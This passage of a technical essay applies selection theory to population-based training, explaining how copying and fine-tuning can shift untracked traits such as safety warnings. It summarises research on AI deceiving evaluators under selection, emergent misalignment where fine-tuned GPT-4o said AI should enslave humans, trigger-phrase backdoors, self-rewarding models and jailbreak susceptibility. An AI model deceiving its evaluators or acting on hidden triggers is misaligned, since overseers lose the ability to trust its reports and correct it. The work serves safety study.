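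Suppose the networks did no further training and the program copied each of the top 8 once per round. The population would then contain 2 copies of the best network after one round, 4 after two, 16 after four and 40 after seven. The table compares this extreme with the favourable case.

| Rounds | Response, fresh variation | Drift, fresh variation | Response, no new variation | Drift, no new variation |
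|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.17 | 0.12 | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −0.34 | 0.17 | −0.30 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.67 | 0.24 | −0.51 | 0.45 |
| 7 | −1.18 | 0.32 | −0.65 | 0.99 |

(Drift is the standard deviation for an uncorrelated trait. The first-row figures differ slightly because the right-hand columns use exactly 40 scores and even copying.)

The response increasingly exceeds the drift when there is fresh variation, but otherwise drift overtakes it. Without fresh variation, every network is a copy of the original leader after seven rounds, with the same trait value. The best of 40 networks has an expected score of 2.16, so its expected trait value is −0.3 × 2.16 = −0.65. A single network's trait varies around that expectation with a standard deviation of 0.96, so warnings would end up more common than at the start in about a quarter of such runs, even though networks that warn more tend to score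 lower. An 80% chance of detecting the response would require about 18 runs.

A steady trend within one run is therefore weak evidence of a systematic effect. If the leading network happens to warn rarely, each round of copying lowers the population's average warning rate, so chance differences no longer cancel out across rounds. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Because PBT has no recombination, all the traits that distinguish the leading network spread together.

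Real runs fall between these extremes, because copies start identical and diverge during training. Some results suggest that copying can still remove too much variation. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* describes experiments in which 32 networks learned to control simulated robots. Every million steps, PBT replaced the worst 8 with altered copies of the best 8. On a two-legged walker, PBT's best network scored 3,822 after 50 million steps, compared with 3,309 for random search. After a billion steps, PBT had reached 3,870 and random search 7,005. PBT had also fallen behind random search on three of the other four robots.

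Poor hyperparameters might explain this, so the researchers repeated the experiment with every hyperparameter fixed and only the weights copied. On some robots, copying still did worse than training 32 networks separately, which suggests that the loss of diversity hurt performance. Copying did better on others, including the walker.

The researchers then split the population into four groups, which copied every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively, and let networks move between groups. The slower groups kept alternatives for longer, and the walker's score after a billion steps rose to 9,545.

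One of the robots also shows how an odd trait could take over. The simulated humanoid can get stuck in solutions such as running on one leg, which scores well until a better gait appears. The paper cites solutions of this kind as the reason a PBT run stopped improving after 340 million steps. Selection depends only on reward, so if the current leader runs on one leg, its gait will spread when the network is copied.

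### Traits that accompany a high score and traits that cause it

A correlation of −0.3 between warnings and score could arise in several ways. Warnings might lower the score because evaluators mark down hesitant answers. A hyperparameter might both raise the score and reduce warnings. Or the networks that lead early in the run might happen to warn less. In each case, the average falls by 0.17 in the first round, because the Price equation contains only the covariance.

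How selection affects warnings in later rounds can depend on why they fell in the first place. If warnings lower a network's score, selection acts on every new difference in warnings that training creates, even when all the networks descend from one founder. If a hyperparameter affects both warnings and score, warnings keep falling only as long as selection keeps shifting that hyperparameter. If the leading lineage happened to warn less, selection has no further effect on warnings once all the networks descend from it.

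An engineer can find out which explanation is right by changing the trait directly, for example by deleting the warnings from some answers, leaving everything else alone and scoring the answers again. If the scores rise, the warnings were lowering them. Comparing networks without changing the trait can't tell the explanations apart, especially late in a run, when the networks are all closely related.

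A trait that raises a network's score now can lower it later. According to *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, lowering the learning rate often brings an immediate gain, so networks with lower rates replace those with higher ones. The remaining networks then explore less and can get stuck. By contrast, good hand-tuned schedules often keep the rate high for much of training (*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, 2021).

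Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, analyses a case in which deception is the trait that causes success. In the model, AI programs design their own successors, and humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. That allocation is the program's fitness. A program's successors can be very different from it, so Harris arranges all possible programs on an infinite branching tree on which no lineage returns to an earlier program.

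Selection alone does not guarantee progress in this model, because fitness can fall towards zero if every program designs a successor worse than itself. Harris therefore assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only reproduces itself. The population can then never permanently lose a good design, and Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest value that any lineage can reach.

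To include deception, Harris splits fitness into two parts:

fitness = contribution of real capability + contribution of deceiving evaluators

A program can have any combination of capability and deception, and each evolves independently of the other. Their sum can approach its maximum only if each approaches its own, so selection drives both to the highest levels they can reach.

Suppose deception in the 40 networks is likewise independent of capability and accounts for 9% of the variance in scores. Its correlation with the score is √0.09 = 0.3, and one round of selection raises deception by 0.17 standard deviations. If the networks then become more alike in capability, until capability and deception contribute equally to the remaining variance, the correlation rises to 0.71 and each round raises deception by 0.40 standard deviations. Selection for deception can therefore become stronger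 as a population matures, even if the evaluators don't change.

Harris's conclusion depends heavily on the two parts being independent. If becoming better at deception made a program less capable, no program could have the maximum of both, and selection would favour whichever combination had the highest total. The model also leaves out evaluators who learn to recognise deception, communication between programs, and merging. Locked copies have no exact counterpart in PBT, because a network that survives a round continues training and may get worse. An engineer could create locked copies by storing old versions of networks and letting them compete again.

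Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than on human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, though programs could still exploit flaws in the test.

### Selecting on two scores

An engineer who knows about an unwanted correlated response can measure the trait and select on it as well. The program could rank the 40 networks by their score plus 0.3 times their rate of warnings, both in standard deviations, as in a breeder's selection index. The rate of warnings would then stay level on average, and the score would rise by 0.53 per round instead of 0.56. This loss is much smaller than in the dairy example because a program can test a network's warnings as often as needed.

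However, a weighted sum can never rank some balanced networks first, even when no other network beats them on both measures. Suppose three networks score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two measures. If the weights add up to 1, the third network always gets a total of 4, while at least one of the others gets 5 or more. *LIBRA* (2026), a paper on tuning the training of large language models, mentions this problem and adds that weighted sums also depend on the scale of each measure and on preferences fixed in advance.

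The dominance ranking that Dushatskiy and colleagues used in their multi-objective PBT needs no weights on the objectives. The program puts the networks that no other network dominates in the first front, then finds the undominated networks among the rest for the second, and continues until every network belongs to a front. Within a front, it ranks the best network on the first objective first, then repeatedly picks the one farthest from those it has already ranked. This favours networks with different trade-offs, which preserves some of the variation that ordinary PBT loses. The rest of the algorithm works as in ordinary PBT.

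One experiment used particle-physics data and two objectives, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the cases a network flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. The researchers judged each method by its hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area of all the combinations of scores that at least one of its networks beats. The table gives average results from ten runs on test data not used for selection.

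| Basis for copying | Hypervolume × 100 |
|---|---|
| No copying (random search) | 36.0 |
| Precision only | 37.4 |
| Recall only | 32.7 |
| Both, with random weights each time | 35.7 |
| Both, using the best of 100 random weightings | 36.5 |
| Both, ranked by dominance | 38.3 |

Dominance did best on this task and every other task in the paper. Unusually, combining the objectives into one number did worse here than selecting on precision alone.

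The difference was much larger for accuracy and adversarial robustness. On CIFAR-10 test images, selecting on accuracy alone gave a hypervolume of 24.5, and selecting by dominance gave 35.0. Random search, a rough control, reached 33.8 on the validation images, close to the 35.4 for dominance. This suggests that selecting on accuracy removed robust networks from the population rather than merely failing to produce them. One likely route is a hyperparameter that sets how much training emphasises robustness, since networks with a low value may gain accuracy and pass the setting on. But hypervolume describes the best trade-offs in a population, so it doesn't measure how far the average network's robustness fell.

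A population needs more networks when there are more objectives. Increasing it from 16 networks to 32 and then to 64 improved the results each time, and the gains were larger with three objectives than with two.

Selecting on a second measure also selects for its errors. Suppose half of the variance in measured warnings reflects useful warnings and the other half comes from empty phrases that the measure counts by mistake. Both are lasting habits, so copies inherit both. An engineer who sees only the total would keep it level by giving it a weight of 0.15. Useful warnings would then fall by 0.09 standard deviations per round, about half as fast as without the correction, while empty phrases would increase by the same amount. If the errors were due to chance instead, they would not accumulate, and repeated measurements would reveal the decline.

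Dominance can make this problem worse. When Dushatskiy and colleagues selected image classifiers for accuracy and fairness, many networks gave every picture the same label, which is useless but counts as perfectly fair. Only another perfectly fair network can dominate one of these, so an accurate network with a small fairness gap can't displace it. They tried ranking networks that were no more accurate than a constant guess below all the others. This reduced the number of useless networks but barely improved the hypervolume.

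Their test results give some reassurance about chance errors. On the particle-physics data, the hypervolume for dominance fell by 0.9 from validation to test data, and the hypervolume for random search, which involves no repeated selection, fell by the same amount. So about 50 rounds of copying had not noticeably fitted the networks to chance features of the validation data. *LIBRA* lists a method called qNEHVI that explicitly accounts for noise by averaging over the uncertainty in each objective. Dushatskiy and colleagues found that multi-objective PBT did better than qNEHVI.

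New test data can't expose an error in the definition of the measure, though, because a classifier that gives every picture the same label is just as "fair" on new pictures. To detect such an error, an engineer needs a different measure of the same trait, such as people reading a sample of the warnings, and must not select on it.

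## Networks with equal test scores and different behaviour

The correlated response in the worked example occurred because the 40 networks differed in how often they warned their users and those with higher scores warned less. Researchers have good evidence that networks trained in the same way differ in traits other than their score. They know much less about how those traits correlate with the score within one population.

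### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training data. Two equations with three unknowns are similarly underspecified, because many solutions satisfy both.

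D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification by training a network several times and changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They check that the networks do equally well on held-out data, then stress-test them. Some tests compare accuracy between groups of people, some use data from a different source, and some alter one feature of an input to see whether the output changes as it should. The researchers found underspecification in every application they examined, including medical imaging and predictions from health records.

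Underspecification differs from a defect that the training data force on every network, because it produces variation among networks that selection can act on. An example of such a defect is a classifier of skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. If ink predicts cancer in the training data, every network that does well on those data will use it. Selection among such networks can't change their reliance on ink, because they don't differ in it.

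In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had already measured how large the differences can be. They further trained 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on held-out sentences ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

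The stress test contained sentence pairs designed to catch networks that use shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows from any other sentence with the same words. When the second sentence was the first with its subject and object swapped, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. But the networks behaved fairly consistently in five of the six main categories of the test. Networks with equal test scores can therefore differ greatly in one trait and hardly at all in another.

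These differences may be hard to erase with further training. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the networks that handled word order and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins, regions of low training error with higher error between them. A PBT copy starts in its parent's basin, so it might keep its parent's strategy, although none of these experiments involved copying.

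Small differences in score, by contrast, can be mostly noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs of BERT on another language task. The 15% of networks with the best validation scores did only 0.09% better than average on the test set. The standard deviation of test error was 0.80%, but the estimated standard deviation of true error, on an unlimited supply of examples, was only 0.21%. The reliability of the score was therefore 0.21²/0.80², or about 0.07. For a larger version of BERT, the two standard deviations were 2.24% and 2.08%, giving a reliability of 0.86. Selecting among the smaller networks would be close to copying at random, so their other traits would mainly drift.

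### Safety-relevant behaviour and the training seed

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small language models further on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and data. They gave the networks 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, networks that differed only in their seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, though randomness in generating the answers may explain some of that range.

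In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of such differences with a design that resembles a twin study. They pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of data, then gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, to produce 150 models. They measured how often each one failed to refuse harmful requests. The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%.

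Most language-model PBT runs start from a single pretrained model, which removes the differences due to data and pretraining. In the study by Chang and colleagues, models with the same data had a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. If later training accounts for 19/(32 + 19) of that variance, models that also share a pretraining run would have a standard deviation of about 2 points. Selection would then have less variation to act on, at least until training under different hyperparameters created new differences.

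Other traits also vary more than the test score. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared language models trained with three seeds and found that their cognitive biases varied more than their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recogniser with six seeds. The share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by 8.57 points on recordings from another source. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors, the error rate varied by 4.68 points.

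The seed with the best score on the familiar recordings had the worst score on the unfamiliar ones. With six seeds, this would happen by chance one time in six, so it is weak evidence of a negative correlation. Ginjala and colleagues also found that the differences in fairness shrank when they roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models to write insecure code, using two seeds per model, and tested them on unrelated questions. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. A significant result with only one seed does not show that the choice of seed determines whether a model becomes broadly misaligned, because the difference between the two seeds may not itself be significant. For one of the three models, the effects were 1.34 and 2.29 points on a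 ten-point scale, and only the larger was significant.

### Sixty runs that graded themselves

The most varied results come from an experiment in which a model set its own rewards. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The 2,400 prompts were mostly moral dilemmas and questions about the model itself. The model was given no criteria and chose a reward from 0 to 9 after each answer.

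Zhong ran 30 seeds with each of two follow-up prompts. One told the model that it was in training and could use the reward to shape itself, and the other only asked it to grade its answer. The grading reply was rewarded only for naming a valid number, so choosing a high grade did not increase the reward. All 60 runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order.

The models ended with noticeably different personas. Some claimed human-like feelings or professed love for the universe, one type spoke like a loyal party member, and others produced strings of hyphenated words or said their own answers deserved full marks. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen, but afterwards some versions called themselves the Guardian Angel of China or Llama-3, which is another company's model.

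Zhong describes the experiment as mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. Many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question, which inflated the number that claimed to be conscious or to have feelings, so Zhong also reported results without those models.

The experiment shows how far networks can diverge with no external constraint on their behaviour, but it can't provide a correlation with a task score because the runs didn't share one. Each model's standard for a good answer also changed during training, which could have amplified small early differences. An ordinary PBT run evaluates every network by the same score, so the differences are likely to be smaller.

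### Correlations between safety and capability

Researchers have measured how safety relates to capability mostly by comparing published models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared 26 chat models by combining each model's results on 12 capability tests into one number. They used the weighted sum that varied most across the models, which accounted for 71% of the variance in the test results. They then calculated the rank correlation between this number and the scores on each safety benchmark, which measures how closely the two rank the models in the same order.

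Two common measures of alignment with human preferences correlated highly with capability, MT-Bench at 0.79 and Chatbot Arena at 0.62. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues warn that developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They also found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability.

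Newer studies report both positive and negative correlations between capability and behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's Chatbot Arena rating and its safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests. Models with higher scores tended to do better on multi-step retail tasks (correlation +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

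Two measures from the same benchmark can correlate differently with task scores. Wang and colleagues asked models to identify unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. MMLU scores correlated at +0.71 with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but at only +0.16 with the share of safe records that a model labelled safe. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for refusal or bias often ranked models differently from other benchmarks for the same concept. A correlation between the task score and one safety benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how selection would affect another safety trait.

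### Why siblings may not follow the same pattern

Published models differ in size, training data and developer, whereas the networks in one PBT population usually share all three. A large company may give its models both more computing power and more safety training, which would produce a correlation between capability and safety across companies even if neither affected the other. A population trained by one company doesn't have this source of correlation.

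The covariance across all models has two parts:

total covariance = covariance between group averages + average covariance within groups

Suppose three groups of three networks have average scores of 42, 62 and 82 and average warning rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. In each group, one network matches both averages, one scores 2 points higher and warns 2 percentage points less often, and one scores 2 points lower and warns 2 percentage points more often. The correlation between score and warning rate is +0.98 across all nine networks but −1 within every group. PBT within any one group would therefore reduce warnings, but someone relying on the correlation across all nine would predict an increase. Breeders avoid this mistake by comparing cows in the same herd.

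In a real example, *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, general knowledge had a correlation of −0.47 with the success rate of attacks. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average weakened the correlation to −0.03, so nearly all of the apparent link between knowledge and safety came from differences between models and between languages.

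Even if the same straight line linked capability and safety everywhere, siblings would show a weaker correlation because their capabilities differ less. Let r be the correlation across published models, and u the siblings' standard deviation in capability divided by that of the published models. If the scatter around the line is the same in both groups, the correlation among siblings is:

r_siblings = ur/√(1 − r² + u²r²)

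With r = 0.79 and u = 0.2, this gives a correlation of 0.25. But scatter due to differences between makers would also shrink, which would raise the correlation again.

Ginjala and colleagues made some of the few measurements within a population of closely related networks. They trained 14 versions of their speech recogniser from the same initial weights, varying the seed and the amount of audio compression. For each version, they divided the error rate of the worst-served group by that of the best-served group. This ratio had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate when the groups were accents, 0.51 when they were ethnicities, and 0.004 when they were genders. With 14 networks, the two lower correlations have standard errors of about 0.2 and 0.3. Selection for fewer errors would probably narrow the gap between accents, but its effect on the gap between men and women cannot be predicted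 from these data.

### Estimating the covariances among networks

To forecast the results of a particular PBT run, an engineer therefore needs to measure the covariances in networks from that run or very similar ones. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for PBT. The following procedure adapts methods that breeders and machine-learning researchers use separately.

1. **Train replicates.** Train the networks independently, without copying, from the same starting model and with hyperparameters from the same range as the planned PBT run. The initial PBT population can serve this purpose until the first round of copying.
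2. **Copy each network once and continue training.** Train the original and its copy separately for as long as PBT would between two rounds. The pair is like identical twins raised apart.
3. **Evaluate each twin separately.** Use different test questions for the two twins.
4. **Calculate covariances across twins.** Compare the score of one twin with the unmeasured trait of the other. Do the same for each trait with itself to obtain the variances.

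The last step removes noise because chance affects the twins independently. Write one twin's score as x + e and the other's trait as y + f, where x and y are the parts that both twins inherited, and e and f are the effects of evaluation and later training. If e and f are independent of each other and of the inherited parts, then:

Cov(x + e, y + f) = Cov(x, y)

These variances and covariances are the counterpart of the G matrix. Like breeders' measurements on relatives, they isolate the part of the correlation seen in individual networks that passes to their copies.

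The replicates must vary in everything that will vary in the PBT run. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained AI agents to operate websites with every combination of several training data samples and several seeds. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in success, while the data sample accounted for 48% on the hardest task. Most of the rest came from uncontrolled differences between runs with the same data and seed. Replicates trained on a single data sample would have missed about half of the variation on that task.

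The results on that task also fell into two clusters, with roughly 30% of runs in the failing one. An average and a standard deviation describe such a trait badly, so an engineer should plot the trait against the score before relying on a forecast that assumes normal distributions.

If training twins is too expensive, repeated evaluation of each network can at least remove the evaluation noise. This noise can be large, as *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found when it repeated the same harmful requests to the same models. At a common setting for random sampling, the average rate at which decisions flipped between refusing and complying was 19.4%. Chang and colleagues collected 20 answers to each request and compared the odd-numbered answers with the even-numbered ones to estimate the reliability of their measurements. They then applied a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman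 published in 1904:

r_corrected = r_observed/√(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.3 to 0.46 if the reliabilities are 0.53 and 0.8. After this correction, the correlation between models in which requests they failed to refuse was 0.98 for models from the same pretraining run and 0.81 for models from separate runs on the same data.

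Testing each network more doesn't make up for having few networks. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded one of their test sets from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the measurement of each network became far more precise, but the spread between seeds barely changed. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, retraining a network changed its score 3.2 times as much as generating new pictures from the same network did. An analysis must therefore take the number of training runs as its sample size, not the number of answers. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) notes that pooling evaluation samples from several runs can understate the differences between runs, and repeats its comparisons with a single score for each run.

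### The cost

The standard error of a correlation r measured in N independent networks is approximately:

(1 − r²)/√(N − 1)

For r = 0.3 and N = 40, the standard error is 0.91/6.24, or about 0.15. A true correlation of 0.3 could therefore easily be estimated as 0.15 or 0.45, and the forecast for one round of copying would vary threefold. The table gives the standard error and computing time for other numbers of networks. The computing times assume that every network needs its own pretraining run of about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, a figure that Chang and colleagues cite for models with 7 billion parameters.

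| Networks | Standard error for r = 0.3 | Pretraining, processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 150,000 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 600,000 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.5 million |
| 400 | 0.05 | 6 million |

Replicates that share a pretrained model take far less compute to train. Even so, an engineer would need about 85 networks for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.1. Correcting for noise also increases the standard error. In the example above, the corrected correlation of 0.46 has a standard error of about 0.22 with 40 networks, even if the reliabilities are known exactly.

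Small samples have already misled researchers in this field. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between scores on two agent-safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

The problem grows with the number of traits. A table for 20 traits contains 190 correlations, and if all the true values were zero, about ten would still appear significant at the 5% level. The engineer can test the strongest ones again in a new set of replicates, but this doubles the number of networks to train. Networks measured later in the PBT run are a poor substitute for new replicates, because copying makes them relatives. Forty networks that descend from two founders provide little more information about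 the founders' differences than the two founders did.

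## Fine-tuning that changes behaviour outside the training task

Covariances among networks, even if measured perfectly, would predict only the changes that occur when PBT copies one network over another. Most of the change in a run happens between copies, while gradient descent adjusts the weights. In the 2017 translation experiment, each network took 2,000 training steps between comparisons. Training can change an unmeasured trait in every network at once, whereas copying can change it only if the networks already differ in it.

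Fine-tuning is the first case where the comparison with breeding fails. It changes a network's weights, and any networks copied from that one inherit the changes. Breeders can treat an animal's genes as fixed from conception and ignore most of what happens to it afterwards, because its offspring won't inherit the effects.

### Why weights are not genes

A gene occupies a locus, the same position on the chromosome in every animal of the species. Breeders can therefore define the average effect of a variant at that locus, and this effect usually changes slowly. The 5,000th weight in one neural network has no counterpart in a network that started from different random weights, because two units in the same layer can trade places, along with all their connections, and leave the network's outputs exactly the same. Weights can be matched by position across networks that descend from one pretrained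 model, but each weight's effect depends on the other weights, which training keeps changing.

Networks in PBT also pass on what they learn. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan's 1987 model, which Frank describes in simplified form, shows how learning can affect selection without such inheritance. Each individual inherits a string of 20 bits, and only one of about a million possible strings succeeds. During its life, an individual tries random changes to its string. Individuals that start close to the successful string find it more often and leave more offspring, but the offspring inherit the parent's original string. Learning therefore changes only the selection term of the Price equation in this model, whereas in PBT it also changes the transmission term.

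The transmission term can easily be the larger of the two. Under the 2017 truncation rule, one round of copying changes a trait by at most about 0.56 standard deviations, even if the trait is perfectly correlated with the score. If each training step changed the trait by 0.001 standard deviations in the same direction, 2,000 steps would change it by 2 standard deviations.

### A gradient step as a response to selection

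We can forecast the effect of training with an equation that closely resembles Lande's. The derivation below is our own, although it builds on Frank's comparison of learning algorithms. It uses these symbols:

- w is the list of a network's weights, and z is the list of its traits.
- J, the Jacobian, is a table with one row per trait and one column per weight. Each entry is the slope of a trait on a weight, with the other weights held constant. Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped.
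- β is the list of slopes of the training objective on the traits.
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step.

Suppose that the objective, which training tries to increase, depends on the weights only through the listed traits. By the chain rule, its slopes on the weights are Jᵀβ. A gradient step therefore changes the weights by:

Δw = ηJᵀβ

A small change in the weights changes the traits by about JΔw, so:

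Δz ≈ ηJJᵀβ

Now consider selection among networks that share an ancestor and have similar weights. Let V be the table of variances and covariances of the weights across this population. A network's traits differ from the average by about J times the difference in its weights, so the covariance table of the traits is JVJᵀ. This table takes the place of G in Lande's equation:

Δz ≈ JVJᵀβ

β contains the slopes of relative fitness on the traits. If β is the same in both equations and every weight varies independently with variance η, selection and one gradient step have the same effect. Frank writes both changes as a force multiplied by a metric, a matrix that determines how far the force moves each parameter. The metric is a covariance matrix in Lande's equation and η times the identity matrix in gradient descent.

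The entry of JJᵀ for two traits is the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's effect on one trait times its effect on the other. This sum corresponds to a genetic covariance. If it is negative, training that raises one trait lowers the other.

A network with two weights, a and b, illustrates the equations. Suppose training rewards the trait X = 2a + b, and nobody measures the trait Y = b − a. The rows of J are (2, 1) and (−1, 1), and their dot product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and β = (1, 0), a gradient step raises a by 0.2 and b by 0.1. The table compares this step with selection in two populations.

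| Process | Change in a | Change in b | Change in X | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| Selection, variance 0.10 in both weights | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| Selection, variance 0.02 in a and 0.18 in b | +0.04 | +0.18 | +0.26 | +0.14 |

In the last row, the networks differ mainly in b, which raises both traits, so selection raises Y while training lowers it. Two gradient steps would outweigh one round of this selection. An engineer who measured the covariance between X and Y across the population would correctly predict the effect of copying but get the direction of the total change wrong.

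Real populations are far more restricted than this example. Forty language models may each have billions of weights, but they differ from their average in at most 39 independent directions. Copying can change the average weights only in those directions, whereas gradient descent can also change them in others.

### Why the forecast soon goes out of date

The Jacobian describes a network at one moment, and it can change as training changes the weights. The effect of a weight in an early layer is multiplied by weights in later layers. Many networks contain units that stay off for some inputs, and a weight leading into such a unit has no effect on the output for those inputs until training turns the unit on.

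To see how much this can matter, suppose X is the same as before but Y = a × b, as if the two weights belonged to successive layers. The network starts with a = −1 and b = 0.2. The slope of Y is then 0.2 with respect to a and −1 with respect to b, so the forecast change in Y is 0.1 × (2 × 0.2 − 1) = −0.06 per step.

| Gradient steps | a | b | Y, forecast from the start | Y, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
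| 0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.32 | −0.24 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.44 | −0.12 |
| 6 | +0.2 | 0.8 | −0.56 | +0.16 |

The rewarded trait, X, rises by 0.5 at every step, so tracking it alone would not show that Y has changed direction. Curved relationships between genes and traits cause similar errors in animal breeding, but one generation of breeding rarely produces as much change as thousands of training steps can.

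Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, provides a way to account for such changes. The starting point is the rule for the change in a product, where a prime marks the later value:

Δ(bx) = bΔx + x′Δb

The first term is the change in x with b held at its old value, and the second is the change in b. Frank shows that the Price equation follows this pattern, as does a standard method in economics for splitting wage gaps between groups. So does Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which holds the average effects of genes constant while their frequencies change. Backpropagation, which computes a neural network's gradients, uses the same chain rule to trace success or failure back to individual weights.

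Such a split only describes the change. To interpret it as cause and effect, we must choose what to hold constant. In the example, Y rose by 0.36 over six steps. If we hold b at its old value first, the change in a contributes +0.24 and the change in b +0.12. If we hold a at its old value first, the change in b contributes −0.60 and the change in a +0.96. Both splits are exact, so there is no single answer to which weight raised Y.

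Frank's 2025 paper compares how algorithms update parameters, and allows for details that ηJJᵀβ leaves out. For example, Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, gives each weight its own step size and adds momentum, which carries past movement forward, so an unmeasured trait could keep changing for a while after the pressure on it has stopped. The 2026 paper interprets the parts of a change. Neither paper can supply the Jacobian of a particular network.

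Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, criticises the 2025 framework as "taxonomic rather than generative" because it can be used to sort an algorithm into parts but not to identify the evolutionary process that would produce it. Grimmer starts from an asexual population whose members inherit the whole genome with small random mutations, and shows that ordinary gradient descent can simulate its evolution if the program adds the right amount of noise. Adam can do the same once its momentum is modified. This result strengthens the link between training and selection, but it concerns how the weights move, and forecasting an unmeasured trait still requires that trait's slopes.

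### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, can change behaviour that seems unrelated to those examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

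According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. It therefore depended on the context in which the model gave the insecure code, as well as on the code itself. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. These models gave misaligned answers to other questions when the trigger was present, but hardly ever without it, so a test without the trigger would have missed the change.

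Each experiment trained a single model and copied nothing, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero and the transmission term accounts for the entire change. In a PBT run on the same data, every network could shift in the same direction, and measuring differences between the networks would not reveal the shift.

A possible explanation, based on the equation ηJJᵀβ, is that many of the weight changes that make insecure code more likely also make misaligned answers more likely. Studies of the models' internal activity support this kind of overlap. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) defined a direction as the average difference between a model's activity during misaligned answers and during aligned ones. Removing that direction from the activity of other models, fine-tuned on different harmful data, greatly reduced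 their misaligned answers. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that one internal feature, associated with morally dubious characters, strongly influenced the behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets the change as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) offers a reason why training fails to find a change that affects only code, which a shared direction does not explain. Training could confine a model's bad advice to one field, but only with a penalty on changes in its behaviour elsewhere. The general solution fitted the training data better for a given amount of weight change. Gradient descent favours such solutions because it moves the weights in the direction that improves the objective fastest.

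The mixed results of Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the overlap varies between models. An estimate from GPT-4o may not apply to another model, so an engineer would have to measure the overlap in the model to be trained.

### When the training reward ignores safety

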